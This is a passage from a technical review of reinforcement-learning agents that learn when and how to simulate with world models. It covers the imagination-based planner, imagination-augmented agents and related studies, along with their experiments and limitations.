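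Part of this gain may come from better settings in general, because Lu and colleagues compared the manager with a single hand-designed schedule, whereas Sivasankar searched for the best settings. The manager could also change how far ahead the robot simulates. On 50 unpublished courses, the advantage in success rate almost disappeared (99.4% against 99.0%), and the robot was slower on average with the learned settings. The reward penalizes collisions and slow driving but not computation, so it did not directly train the manager to compute less.

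### Trusting a learned model in some places and not others

A model learned while the agent acts may be reliable in familiar situations and useless in others. In *Improving robot dual-system motor learning with intrinsically motivated meta-control* (Hafez, Weber and colleagues, 2020), a child-sized humanoid robot decided at each step whether to plan with such a model or follow a model-free policy. It learned in simulation to grasp a glass using camera images.

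A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. The agent divides the space of these lists into regions as it explores, and each region has its own small world model. The agent tracks the average error $\bar e$ of each region's latest 40 predictions and compares it with the average 20 steps earlier:

$$\text{LP}_t = \bar e_{t-20} - \bar e_t .$$

If this "learning progress" is zero or positive, the agent plans. It runs the model forward from the current state, using the policy's actions, until the rollout enters a region with negative progress or reaches six steps. It then adjusts the imagined actions by gradient descent to increase the predicted reward, and executes the first one. If progress in the current region is negative, the agent takes the policy's action without planning. The manager follows this fixed rule and does not learn, although its choices change as the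 models change.

The rule measures whether a model is improving, not whether it is accurate. The agent therefore trusts the model in a region where its average error has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, but not in one where it has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, even though the model is still far better there. Hafez and colleagues partly offset this with an extra reward for actions that lead to rising prediction errors, which sends the robot to places where the model needs more data.

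The method greatly improved results in training. A successful grasp earned 1 and knocking over the glass earned −1. With only these rewards, DDPG, a standard model-free method, finished with an average of −0.9 by itself and 0.7 with the planning rule. In a separate comparison, the new method reached 0.62, while an earlier method that tracks progress for the model as a whole and always plans three steps ahead reached 0.24. The two methods differ in both the measure of trust and the planning distance, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

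Hafez and colleagues then tested each trained policy 25 times on the physical robot. The policy trained with the new rule succeeded 19 times, and the one trained with the earlier method succeeded 11 times. When training also included a reward for getting close to the glass, the policies succeeded 20 and 17 times, respectively. The physical robot ran only the policy network, without a world model or a manager, so these results show that planning had produced a better policy in training. They do not measure the benefit of choosing between the model and the policy while acting.

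### How far to trust a model during training

Dyna-style agents simulate only for training. The longer their rollouts, the more they rely on the model and the further they get from real experience. Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022), in *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, trained a manager to adjust this length as the agent learns. When the agent acts, it follows its policy without simulating, so the manager affects its actions only through training.

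Every 10,000 real steps, the manager can increase the rollout length by half, halve it or leave it unchanged, up to a maximum of 32. Its inputs are the current length, the number of real steps left, the agent's average return and two measures of the model's error. One of these measures is the signed gap between predicted and actual returns, which shows whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic. The manager's reward is the change in the agent's average return since the last adjustment. These changes add up to the quality of the final policy, so the manager can still benefit from a choice that lowers the return at first if it raises the return enough later.

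Bhatia and colleagues kept the total number of imagined steps constant by running fewer rollouts when each was longer. The manager can therefore adjust how far to trust the model without changing the amount of computation, so the method needs no penalty for computation.

They tested it on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and swinging up a two-part pendulum, after changing details such as the strength of gravity. Each score is an average over 100 complete training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

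| Rollout length | Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| No model | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| Fixed at 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| Fixed at 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Rising to 32, then falling to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
| Set by the manager | −160.0 | −130.7 |

The manager did best on both problems, beating the best schedule by about three standard errors on the car and two on the pendulum. On the car, it usually raised the rollout length and then lowered it, much like the best schedule. On the pendulum, it mostly kept rollouts short and finally stopped using the model. Bhatia and colleagues did not test any fixed length between 0 and 16, so a short constant length might have done nearly as well on the pendulum.

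Training the manager took 2,000 complete training runs of the agent on each problem. For the car, that meant 300 million steps to improve runs of 150,000 steps. This can be worthwhile only if the training runs take place in a simulator, where steps are plentiful, and the manager then works in a setting where real steps are scarce. The altered test problems were meant to imitate that situation.

Training data can also come from several simulators that use different amounts of the simulation budget. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) trains three candidate policies at once and chooses the simulator expected to provide the most information about which policy is best per unit of budget. If no simulator reaches a threshold on this measure, the method uses the most accurate one. In tests with a simulated running robot and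 three simulators that used less of the budget but had the wrong gravity, this rule gave the highest return at every budget. Dividing the budget equally among the simulators did almost as well when the budget was large, but much worse when it was small.

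## The imagination-based planner: building a plan over several actions

The metacontroller acts only once per episode. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li et al., 2017) extended the design to tasks that take several actions. Its agent, the imagination-based planner, can build a plan before acting by simulating one action, then simulating another from the predicted state. The planner's manager therefore decides both whether to simulate and which state to simulate from.

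### Choosing a state to imagine from

The planner has a manager, a controller, a memory and one world model. Let $s_j$ be the real state after $j$ executed actions, and let $\hat s_{j,k}$ be the state that the model predicts in the $k$-th ponder step since then. The real state also counts as the first possible starting point, so $\hat s_{j,0} = s_j$. After $k$ ponder steps, the manager chooses one option from

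$$\{\text{act},\ \hat s_{j,0},\ \hat s_{j,1},\ \ldots,\ \hat s_{j,k}\}.$$

Pascanu and colleagues call this choice the *route*. If the manager chooses "act", the controller proposes an action for the real state and the agent executes it. If the manager chooses one of the states, the controller proposes an action for that state, and the world model predicts the next state and the reward. The memory records the result in both cases. After the agent executes an action, the set of imagined states starts over, with the new real state as the only starting point.

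The memory is an LSTM, as in the metacontroller. At every step it takes in the route, the real state, the state the agent started from, the action, the resulting state and reward, and the number of actions and ponder steps so far. It compresses this into a vector called the *plan context*, which both the manager and the controller take as input. In the spaceship version, the manager's only inputs are this vector and the real state, so it gets information about the imagined states only through the memory.

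The agent has no other record of its plan, such as a list of actions to carry out in order. When the manager chooses to act, the controller produces a new action from the real state and the plan context, and this action may differ from any the agent has simulated. As with the metacontroller, the agent never tests the final action in its model before taking it. Because the controller produces each action at the time of acting, it can adjust the rest of the plan if an earlier action turns out differently than predicted.

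### One-step, chain and tree strategies

Pascanu and colleagues compared three strategies, which differ only in the states the manager may choose:

- **One-step:** every ponder step starts from the real state, so the agent compares alternatives for its next action only.
- **n-step:** every ponder step starts from the latest imagined state, which produces a single chain of actions.
- **Tree:** a ponder step can start from the real state or from any state imagined since the last executed action.

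Suppose a spaceship agent using the tree strategy takes four ponder steps:

1. From the real state S, a first burn leads to A.
2. From A, a second burn leads to B, where the ship is falling towards a planet.
3. The manager returns to S, and a different first burn leads to C.
4. From C, a second burn leads to D, close to the mothership.

The agent has now built a tree with S at the root and two branches, S–A–B and S–C–D. The manager can choose to act, and the controller can fire a burn like the one that led to C. In four steps, a one-step agent could have tried four different first burns but would not have seen what could follow any of them. An n-step agent would have had to continue from B, the bad position, for its last two steps.

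The full tree strategy gives the manager one more option after every ponder step, so it can choose the starting points for four steps in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and for six steps in 720 ways. Pascanu and colleagues did not test this strategy on the spaceship. They let the manager choose only between acting, imagining from the real state and imagining from the latest imagined state, presumably because a fixed number of options was easier to train. This leaves 8 ways to choose the starting points for four steps and 32 for six. In the example, the agent could still build both branches, but after reaching B it could not go back to A and try another second burn there, because every new branch has to start at the root.

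The paper's pseudocode contains what must be a mistake. In it, the agent acts if the manager chooses "act" *or* if the number of ponder steps so far is below the maximum. Since that number starts at zero, the agent would always act at once and never imagine anything. The agent is evidently meant to act if the manager chooses "act" or if it has used up its ponder steps.

### Who pays for imagination

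The planner's parts train on separate losses, as in the metacontroller. The controller and memory minimize the task loss alone. The manager also pays for imagination, at a price that can now change during an episode, so it minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}} + \sum_j \tau_j\, n_j ,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of ponder steps the agent takes after $j$ executed actions and $\tau_j$ is the price of each one at that point. The manager receives each charge when it takes the step, but the loss for missing the target arrives only at the end of the episode.

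Only the manager is penalized for computation, so the controller isn't trained to find a good burn in two ponder steps instead of four. Adding the penalty to the controller's loss would not alone change this, because the controller's gradient treats the manager's choices, and therefore the total penalty, as constants. As in the metacontroller, that gradient is computed through a model, and here it runs back through all the real and imagined actions of the episode.

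### Flying the spaceship with several burns

The test problem is a harder version of the original single-burn task, with five planets in every scene and 11 time steps of coasting after each burn. Small burns are free, but stronger ones use paid fuel:

$$\text{fuel cost} = \max\big(0,\ (\text{force} - 8) \times \text{price}\big).$$

The fuel price is 0.0002 or 0.0004, so at the higher price a burn with a force of 28 adds 0.008 to the task loss. The rest of the task loss depends on how far the ship ends up from the mothership. Random noise disturbs each burn in proportion to its strength, so strong burns are less predictable, which limits how precisely the agent can plan ahead.

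In the first experiment, the agents used the one-step strategy and were not penalized for imagining. Pascanu and colleagues gave them one, two or three burns and allowed a maximum of zero, one or two ponder steps before each burn. Each increase in this maximum lowered the task loss. Agents with three burns often used the first two to reach open space, presumably to get away from the strongest gravity, and the last one to head for the mothership. The agents without ponder steps had also learned through the world model, so the difference in loss comes from simulating while acting.

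The second experiment imposed a constant penalty τ on each ponder step. The agent had three burns per episode and could take at most two ponder steps before each, for a maximum of six ponder steps. As τ rose from 0.0001 to 1, the average number of ponder steps fell smoothly to zero and the task loss increased.

Even at the lowest penalties for imagination, the agent did not take all six imagination steps. Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. A manager that tossed a fair coin at every choice would average only 2.25 steps per episode, so the bonus reduces the number of steps when the best policy is to use all of them.

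These experiments show that the manager responds to the penalty for imagining, but not that it chooses well from one scene to the next. Pascanu and colleagues did not compare the planner's total loss with that of the best fixed-budget agent, as Hamrick and colleagues had done for the metacontroller. Pascanu, Weber and colleagues (2017) write in the DeepMind blog post *Agents that imagine and plan* that an agent with a manager can tell scenes with strong gravity from scenes with weak gravity, which need different numbers of steps, but the planner paper doesn't measure this. The best evidence for it is still the metacontroller's moderate correlation between difficulty and effort.

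### When imagination gets more expensive after each action

When the penalty for each ponder step is constant, the agent has little reason to plan several actions ahead, because it can simulate the first burn, fire, see where the ship has gone, and then simulate the second burn from there. To compare the three strategies, Pascanu and colleagues set no penalty for ponder steps before the first burn, then raised the penalty by 0.5 after each executed action. A rising penalty can represent a situation in which the agent has time to think before it starts but has to react quickly once it is moving.

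With this penalty on imagination, the tree agent had the lowest task loss, followed by the n-step agent and then the one-step agent, at both fuel penalties. The tree agent's advantage was larger when Pascanu and colleagues allowed up to six ponder steps per action than when they allowed up to three. According to the blog post, an agent facing a rising penalty imagines a chain of several actions early and later relies on that plan without imagining again.

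This result depends largely on how the penalty for imagining is scheduled. The task losses are mostly between about 0.1 and 0.5, judging by the scales of Pascanu and colleagues' plots. If the penalty is in the same units, one ponder step after the first burn adds about as much loss as the widest miss shown. A good policy for the manager would then be to do all its imagining before the first burn. At that stage the one-step agent can test only the first burn, while the other agents can test a whole sequence. With a constant penalty, the one-step agent could test each burn from the ship's true position at little extra loss, and the agents might rank differently. Pascanu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

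The number of burns may also explain why the tree agent gained more from a larger maximum. If the ship has three burns, a chain covers the whole flight in three ponder steps, and a longer chain simulates burns the ship will never fire. A tree agent can instead go back to the start and use the next three steps to test a second complete plan.

### Searching mazes

Pascanu and colleagues ran a second set of experiments, which they call preliminary, in small grid mazes. The agent was given a perfect world model, so it didn't have to learn one. Its controller was a table with one value for each move from each square. The agent had to use the same table wherever the goal was, although the best move from a square depends on the goal's location. Without imagination, it could do no better than always head for the nearest possible goal.

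The agent can correct the table by simulating moves to learn which paths lead to the goal in this episode. It records temporary changes in a second table, which serves as the plan context, and the controller then chooses moves using the sum of the two tables. The agent loses 1 point per move and, on reaching the goal, gains 1 point for each of its 20 moves it hasn't used. A goal six moves away is therefore worth at best −6 + 14 = 8 points, which the paper divides by 20 and reports as 0.4.

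The first maze study used a single maze with four possible goals, and the agent trained on only three. The manager followed a fixed rule and did not learn. It always continued from the end of the most promising branch so far. With enough ponder steps, the agent reached all four goals, including the one it had not trained on. Pascanu and colleagues illustrate this with budgets of 5 to 15 steps. Search with a perfect model can therefore make up for a poor table, but the result is not evidence about learned control of imagination because the rule was fixed.

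The second study used several 5×5 mazes with different numbers of possible goals. Each maze had its own table, but all shared one learned manager, a neural network that took the map, the table and the temporary changes as input. In one maze with two possible goals, the agent could tell the goals apart only by simulating several moves in a row. In another with four possible goals, a single chain of simulated moves was a poor strategy because it could not return to the start to check a different goal.

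The tree agent could search deeply in one maze and widely in another. Its average reward was roughly 25% closer to the optimum than that of the one-step or n-step agent. All three had a maximum of four ponder steps, so the advantage should come mainly from where the tree agent imagined rather than from imagining more. The tree agent also varied its search a good deal. The most common tree shape accounted for 21.9% of its trees, and the ten most common shapes covered about 95%.

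This experiment met a condition that the two-expert metacontroller lacked, because each fixed strategy suited some mazes and not others. The manager could also recognize which kind of maze it was in, since Pascanu and colleagues deliberately matched the layout of the walls to the number of possible goals. Two things limit the result:

- They did not include the fixed rule from the single-maze study in this comparison. That rule can also search deeply or widely as needed, so the study doesn't show that a manager has to learn to do this.
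- They report the agents' rewards over the course of training on a handful of mazes, not on mazes kept back for testing. A manager could do well by learning one search pattern for each maze.

Tasfi and Capretz (2018), in *Dynamic Planning Networks*, make a similar objection, describing the mazes as "an extremely limited set of small maps".

### Overlapping paths and macro-actions

The mazes also exposed a problem with allowing the manager to return only to the root. Suppose a corridor of three squares leads to a junction, and the goal is two squares to the left or two squares to the right. The agent simulates the corridor and the left branch in five ponder steps and doesn't find the goal. To check the right branch, it has to start again from the root, which takes another five steps. Three of the ten steps repeat the corridor, so seven would be enough if the manager could return to the junction.

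Longer shared paths waste more steps, and each new branch repeats the waste. Pascanu and colleagues tried to reduce it in larger, 7×7 mazes by having the manager plan with *macro-actions*, fixed-length sequences of two or four moves that the controller chooses. The tree becomes shallower because the manager makes one decision per sequence instead of one per move. Each point in the tree also has more possible continuations, because there are more possible sequences than single moves.

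All the agents in this test could take at most eight ponder steps. The tree agents with two-move and four-move macro-actions did better than the one with single moves. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that single moves make learning harder because the manager must make a longer series of choices before it gets any useful reward.

Macro-actions shorten the series of choices that the manager has to learn, but they may also help by allowing more simulation. The paper doesn't specify whether a four-move macro-action uses one of the eight ponder steps or four. If it uses one, the macro-action agent could simulate up to 32 moves while the single-move agent could simulate only 8, and part of the improvement would come from the extra computation. Even with macro-actions, the agent still has to simulate the shared corridor again, though it may need fewer decisions to do so.

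### Later tests of branching

Tasfi and Capretz tested the three strategies with no penalty for imagining. Their agent always takes three ponder steps before each action. It can imagine from the real state, the latest imagined state or the one before that. With only three steps, these options include every state in the tree, so the agent can build any tree that the full version of the planner could.

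The planner was also tested on a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into goals on an 8×8 grid, with a new random layout in each episode. The agent with all the options did best, followed by one limited to a chain and then one limited to one-step imagination, the same order as in the spaceship task. This suggests that the advantage of trees does not depend entirely on the rising price, although each result averages only three training runs. Unlike in the mazes, the world model was learned.

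The agent differs from the planner in two other ways that might make it easier to train. First, it uses separate policies for imagined and real actions, whereas one controller proposes both in Pascanu and colleagues' planner. Tasfi and Capretz separated the policies because they found that a single policy performed poorly. Second, the agent receives a reward after every ponder step, equal to the estimated value of the imagined state plus the amount by which that state changes the internal activity of the network that chooses real actions. The planner's manager gets no signal about whether a ponder step helped until the episode ends.

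*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, calls the planner's penalty for each planning step "very task specific". The planner's searches were also small. The spaceship agent in the penalty experiment made at most two model calls before each burn, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a Go program with a hand-designed search, made about 320,000 before each move by the survey's estimate. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) point out another limitation in *Thinker*, which is that training imagined actions with gradients through the model mainly suits tasks with continuous actions.

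The same strategies later appeared in Agima, a much larger system described in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026). Agima is a single model with 14 billion parameters that proposes actions and generates pictures of their results. Its main test is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Agima first learned from written-out examples of imagination, in three versions. The first imagines a single chain of moves. The second also tries alternative moves at some states along the chain, then continues with the main plan. The third compares two complete plans.

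The agent trained on puzzles with two boxes. In the tests, it had to produce its whole plan before seeing the result of any real move. The table shows the percentage of puzzles it solved. "Forks" are puzzles that depend on a critical choice of move, and "deadlocks" are puzzles in which the consequences of a mistake appear later.

| Test | Single chain | Chain with side branches | Two complete plans |
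|---|---|---|---|
| Forks, two boxes | 87% | 84% | **93%** |
| Forks, three boxes | 34% | 39% | **46%** |
| Forks, four boxes | 22% | **32%** | 22% |
| Deadlocks, two boxes | 22% | 30% | **60%** |
| Deadlocks, three boxes | 39% | 39% | **48%** |
| Deadlocks, four boxes | 27% | **32%** | 24% |

Comparing complete plans worked best with two or three boxes, and side branches worked best with four. One possible reason is that a side branch depends on one extra prediction, whereas a second plan depends on a long series of them, which may be less reliable with more boxes than the model saw in training. Side branches also avoid the overlap problem in the mazes, because the earlier pictures stay available to the model and it can try another move halfway along a plan without simulating the first half again.

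Further reinforcement learning then rewarded Agima only for solving the puzzle, with no penalty for imagination. Before this training, the first plan had failed in 32% of the cases where the agent made a second one. Afterwards, it had failed in 100% of them, so the agent had stopped making second plans when the first one worked. The version with side branches tried an average of 1.95 alternatives per puzzle, up from 1.70, and concentrated them on states where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable. The total number of imagined pictures did not increase. An agent can therefore learn to imagine selectively without a penalty for each imagined step, although a reward for success alone does not favour the shorter of two successful plans.

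## Imagination-augmented agents: learning to interpret imperfect simulations

The imagination-augmented agent (I2A), which DeepMind also introduced in 2017, learns to use the results of simulations even when its world model makes mistakes. Unlike the metacontroller and the imagination-based planner, it does not learn how much to simulate. It has a fixed budget of one rollout per available action before every move, and all rollouts have the same length. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on the puzzle game Sokoban and a simplified version of Pac-Man.

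In a DeepMind blog post covering both I2A and the planner, Pascanu and colleagues write that the agents adapt the number of imagined trajectories to the problem, but this does not apply to I2A.

### From simulated pictures to a move

I2A works from pictures of the game. In the main Sokoban experiments it has five actions and simulates five steps ahead. It chooses each move as follows:

1. The world model takes the current picture and the first of the five actions, and predicts the next picture and the reward.
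2. A small network called the *rollout policy* chooses another action from the predicted picture. The world model predicts the result, and the two networks take turns until the rollout has five steps.
3. The agent does the same for each of the other four actions.
4. A *rollout encoder* turns each rollout into a summary of 512 numbers.
5. An *aggregator* joins the five summaries into one list of 2,560 numbers.
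6. A *model-free path*, a network that sees only the real picture, produces its own summary. The final layers combine this with the list and output a probability for each action.

Weber and colleagues trained the world model first and then kept it fixed. Its training data came from a partly trained model-free agent, because the model also has to learn to predict rewards, and an agent that moves at random sees few of them in some of the games.

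The full agent can't choose the actions inside its own rollouts, because each of those choices would need five more rollouts, and so on without end. Instead, the rollout policy learns to imitate the full agent, a technique called *distillation*. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log \hat\pi(a \mid o),$$

where $o$ is the real picture, $\pi$ the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ the rollout policy and $\beta$ the weight of this term. For a given $\pi$, the loss is lowest when the two policies agree. The rollouts then roughly follow the moves the agent would make, which tend to earn more than random ones. The copy is imperfect and less decisive than the original, so it also tries some alternatives.

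The rollout encoder is an LSTM that reads the predicted pictures and rewards from the last step back to the first. Many planning methods also compute values backward from the end of a path, but Weber and colleagues found that the encoder's reading direction made little difference. The encoder learns what to include in its summary from the rewards the agent earns in the real game, through a method related to REINFORCE that also trains the model-free path and the final layers. For example, a summary could record that a box ends up stuck against a wall, even if the model predicts no penalty for it.

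Training includes an entropy bonus on the agent's real moves. The bonus cannot cause the needless simulation seen in the metacontroller, because the amount of simulation is fixed. A penalty on computation would serve no purpose for the same reason. The agent makes 25 model calls before every move, even when it is only walking down a corridor. Weber and colleagues expected I2A to benefit from methods that vary the amount of computation, such as Graves's adaptive computation time.

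### Sokoban results

As in Agima's tests, a careless push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. Weber and colleagues used levels with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. Their program builds each level by playing backwards from the solved position, pulling boxes away from their targets, so every level has a solution. Of 40 million generated levels, fewer than 0.7% were repeats, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing them.

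The agent earns 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each time step. These are the results after about a billion steps of training:

| Agent | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Model-free | under 60% |
| Model-free, larger network | 70% |
| I2A, rollouts of 5 steps | 85% |
| I2A, rollouts of 15 steps | over 90% |

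Longer rollouts helped, but each increase in length helped less than the last. The best agents needed about 50 moves to solve a level, so a five-step rollout covers only about a tenth of a solution, but it can still reveal a push that the agent could never undo. The agent with 15-step rollouts was much slower, and Weber and colleagues used five steps in the remaining Sokoban experiments.

Training the world model took fewer than 100 million extra frames of play. Even counting those frames, I2A had overtaken the model-free agents after about 300 million.

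### The copy-model control

I2A has an LSTM that the model-free agent lacks, and it does more computation before each move. Either difference, rather than its simulations, could explain its better score. Weber and colleagues tested this with a *copy-model* agent, in which they replaced the world model with a function that returns the current picture unchanged. This agent has the same architecture, the same number of trainable parameters and essentially the same amount of computation as I2A, but its "rollouts" only repeat the current picture and contain no information about the future.

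The copy-model agent did far worse than I2A on Sokoban, so the extra machinery was not enough without the predictions.

In a further test, the agent received predicted pictures but no predicted rewards. It learned more slowly, but after three billion steps it solved close to 80% of levels, a rate the model-free agent never reached. Classical planning methods usually depend on predicted rewards, whereas I2A could get most of the useful information from the pictures.

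However, the copy-model control cannot rule out that a better model-free network would have solved Sokoban without simulation. The original model-free agent used only three convolutional layers to process the image. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained I2A again, with 15-step rollouts, and compared it with a deeper convolutional network that had about a quarter as many parameters. I2A solved 84% of the test levels, and the deeper network solved 92%. Their I2A scored below the 90% they quote for the original, which they attribute to using a fixed set of training levels and to training the world model alongside the agent. But the deeper network's score is slightly above the original I2A's as well.

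The 2017 scores are therefore of historical interest. They are good evidence that simulation helped this architecture, but weak evidence that Sokoban requires simulation. In the same comparison, a recurrent model-free network solved 99% of levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates whether a network of that kind plans internally. Among agents with a world model, Chung and colleagues' Thinker reached 94.5% after only 50 million frames.

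### Levels with more boxes

Weber and colleagues trained the agents on levels with four boxes and then tested them on levels with one to seven.

| Boxes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2A | 99.5% | 97% | 92% | 87% | 77% | 66% | 53% |
| Model-free | 97% | 87% | 72% | 60% | 47% | 32% | 23% |

With seven boxes, I2A solved more than twice as many levels as the model-free agent. The rules for pushing a box don't depend on how many boxes there are, so the world model could probably still make useful predictions.

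The table also supports a more modest reading. Simulation kept I2A ahead on unfamiliar levels, but between four and seven boxes its success rate fell almost as steeply as the model-free agent's, by 34 percentage points compared with 37.

### When the world model is wrong

Agents usually evaluate a rollout by adding up the rewards it predicts. If the model is wrong, so is the sum, and an agent that picks the action with the highest sum may be picking the one whose rewards the model overestimates most. I2A's encoder can instead learn which parts of a rollout to rely on.

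To test this, Weber and colleagues trained a second world model with fewer parameters. Its errors built up over a rollout until boxes or other objects vanished or appeared twice. They compared I2A with a simple search that has no encoder. For each action $a$, the search runs one rollout and computes

$$\hat G(a) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_t + V(\hat s_{\text{last}}).$$

$\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. $V$ is a learned estimate of the return after the last predicted state, $\hat s_{\text{last}}$. The search favours actions with a high $\hat G$.

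With the accurate model, the search did about as well as the model-free agent. With the poor model, its performance collapsed, even though Weber and colleagues had picked the best rollout length, from one to five steps, for each model. I2A did about equally well with either model.

The formula suggests why the search is fragile. Five ordinary steps in Sokoban add up to a reward of about −0.5, while solving the level is worth 10, so $V$ often determines the result of the comparison. But $V$ depends on the last predicted picture, where errors have had the most time to build up. The encoder receives every step, and Weber and colleagues infer that it learned to use the early predictions and ignore the later ones.

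The search also lacks a model-free path, so its collapse isn't due only to the missing encoder. But that path can't explain I2A's success with the poor model. If I2A had ignored its rollouts, it should have done little better than the model-free agents, which solved at most 70% of levels, so it must have been getting useful information from the flawed predictions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. The curves for the search come from single training runs, whereas most results in the paper are averages over the best three agents. Also, the I2A with the poor model finished ahead of the one with the good model. A referee in the NIPS reviews of *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) was surprised to find no explanation for this. The final paper suggests that random differences between the networks at the start of training were the cause,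 but does not exclude the possibility that the noise itself helped.

The encoder learned with the same model it later used, so it could adapt to that model's typical errors. The experiment does not show how well I2A would perform if the model made new kinds of errors after training.

The result still contrasts with that of the metacontroller, which did very poorly with its less accurate expert. One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A spaceship's burn has to be right for the whole flight, and the less accurate expert predicted only the end point. In Sokoban, the first step or two of a rollout may be enough to rule out a bad push, and a poor model can often predict those steps correctly.

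### Fewer model calls than tree search

Weber and colleagues also compared I2A with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-designed method that builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, describe a simulation in these stages:

1. Starting from the current state, the search follows moves through the tree until it reaches a state it has not visited before.
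2. It estimates the value of this new state, either by playing on at random or with a trained *value network*.
3. It goes back along the path and updates two statistics for each move, the average value found after it and the number of visits.

In the UCT version, the search always follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of move $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the state and the move, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. Suppose $c$ = 1 and a state has had ten visits. Move A has an average value of 0.6 after eight visits, and move B has 0.4 after two. Their scores are 1.14 and 1.47, so the search tries B next, although A looks better so far. After the last simulation, the agent plays the move with the best statistics.

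To solve 87% of levels, I2A needed about 1,400 model calls per level and tree search needed about 25,000. The tree search had a perfect model of the game, and Weber and colleagues trained its value network on the same total amount of data as I2A.

The figure of 1,400 is consistent with the agent's design. A solution takes about 50 moves, and before each move the agent runs five rollouts of five steps, which makes 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 calls. Unsolved levels run to the limit of 120 moves. If 87% of levels take 50 moves and 13% take 120, the average is 59 moves, or about 1,480 calls.

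Part of the gap arises because Weber and colleagues gave the tree search a value network but no learned policy to suggest promising moves, whereas I2A's rollouts follow one. In experiments by Guez, Weber and colleagues, tree search with 25 simulations per move solved about 30% of levels with a value network alone and about 65% with a learned policy as well. I2A solved 87% with 25 model calls per move. The experiments differ in other ways, but adding a learned policy to the tree search would probably have narrowed the gap considerably without closing it.

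The comparison also leaves out training. A billion training steps with 25 model calls each take 25 billion calls. I2A saves about 23,600 calls per level, so it would have to play about a million levels to offset the calls used in training. This may be worthwhile for a game that an agent plays constantly.

Weber and colleagues then added a second layer of simulation. I2A plays the whole level inside an almost perfect world model, and if it fails, it starts again, up to ten times. As soon as an attempt succeeds, the agent plays those moves in the real game. This raised the success rate from 87% to 95% and used about 4,000 model calls per level on average. Tree search used 100,000 to reach the same success rate. Ten complete attempts at every level would take at least about 14,000 calls.

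This version does vary its computation, making one attempt on easy levels and several on hard ones, but it uses a fixed stopping rule instead of a learned manager. The rule works because the model can show whether an attempt has solved the level. The spaceship agent had no equally clear signal, since a better burn might always exist.

### One world model for five games

MiniPacman is a small maze game with food, ghosts and power pills, which let the player eat ghosts for a short time. Weber and colleagues made five tasks from it by changing the rewards and the rule for when a level ends. "Regular" rewards eating food, for example, while "Hunt" and "Ambush" mainly reward eating ghosts. The ghosts and the player move the same way in every task, so one world model worked for all five. The model predicted events such as "the player eats a ghost", and those events determined the rewards in each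 task.

The table shows the scores after 300 million steps. The last column gives the copy-model agent's improvement over the model-free agent as a share of I2A's improvement.

| Task | Model-free | Copy-model | I2A | Share reached without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 192 | **919** | 859 | 109% |
| Avoid | −16 | 3 | **23** | 49% |
| Hunt | −35 | 33 | **334** | 18% |
| Ambush | −40 | −30 | **294** | 3% |
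| Rush | 1.3 | 178 | **214** | 83% |

The copy-model agent did best in the regular game, where the player earns points for food at almost every turn, and the whole improvement there came from the larger network and its extra computation. These also produced most of the improvement in Rush, where the player collects power pills. Predictions accounted for nearly all of the gain only in Hunt and Ambush, where the player has to catch ghosts. The ghosts flee after the player eats a power pill and otherwise give chase, so it helps to know where they will go. Without the copy-model control, simulation would have appeared to help in all five tasks.

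Weber and colleagues designed a separate world model for each of the two games. This concerned another NIPS referee, because it was unclear how much engineering a new game would require.

### Learning which actions to simulate

I2A's world model generates a full image at every simulated step, which the encoder then processes. *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with a *state-space model*. This model compresses the current image once into a compact internal state, then predicts each later state from the previous state and the action. The agent uses these states directly, so the model doesn't have to generate images.

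On Atari games, such a model ran 5.2 times as fast as one that draws every frame, and 13.6 times as fast if each step also skipped several frames. I2A with the picture-drawing model required too much computation to run on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. With the fast model, four simulated steps covered 48 steps of the game, and I2A again beat both the model-free agent and a copy-model agent. I2A also scored much higher when it read the compact states than when it read pictures drawn from them.

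Buesing and colleagues built one model that predicts a single future and another that samples from several possible futures, which suits a game with unpredictable ghosts. The sampling model matched the real game more closely, but agents that used it scored far lower. The researchers suggest that five rollouts are too few when the predictions are random, because the summaries then change a lot from one moment to the next.

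Buesing and colleagues also asked which actions an agent should simulate. In the original I2A, the rollout policy imitates the agent, so the rollouts show what the agent would probably do. But simulating an unlikely move may be more informative. A player unsure whether a corridor is safe might want to simulate running straight at a ghost without intending to do it. They therefore trained the rollout policy to choose actions whose simulated results help the agent get more reward in the real game, an approach they call *learning to query*.

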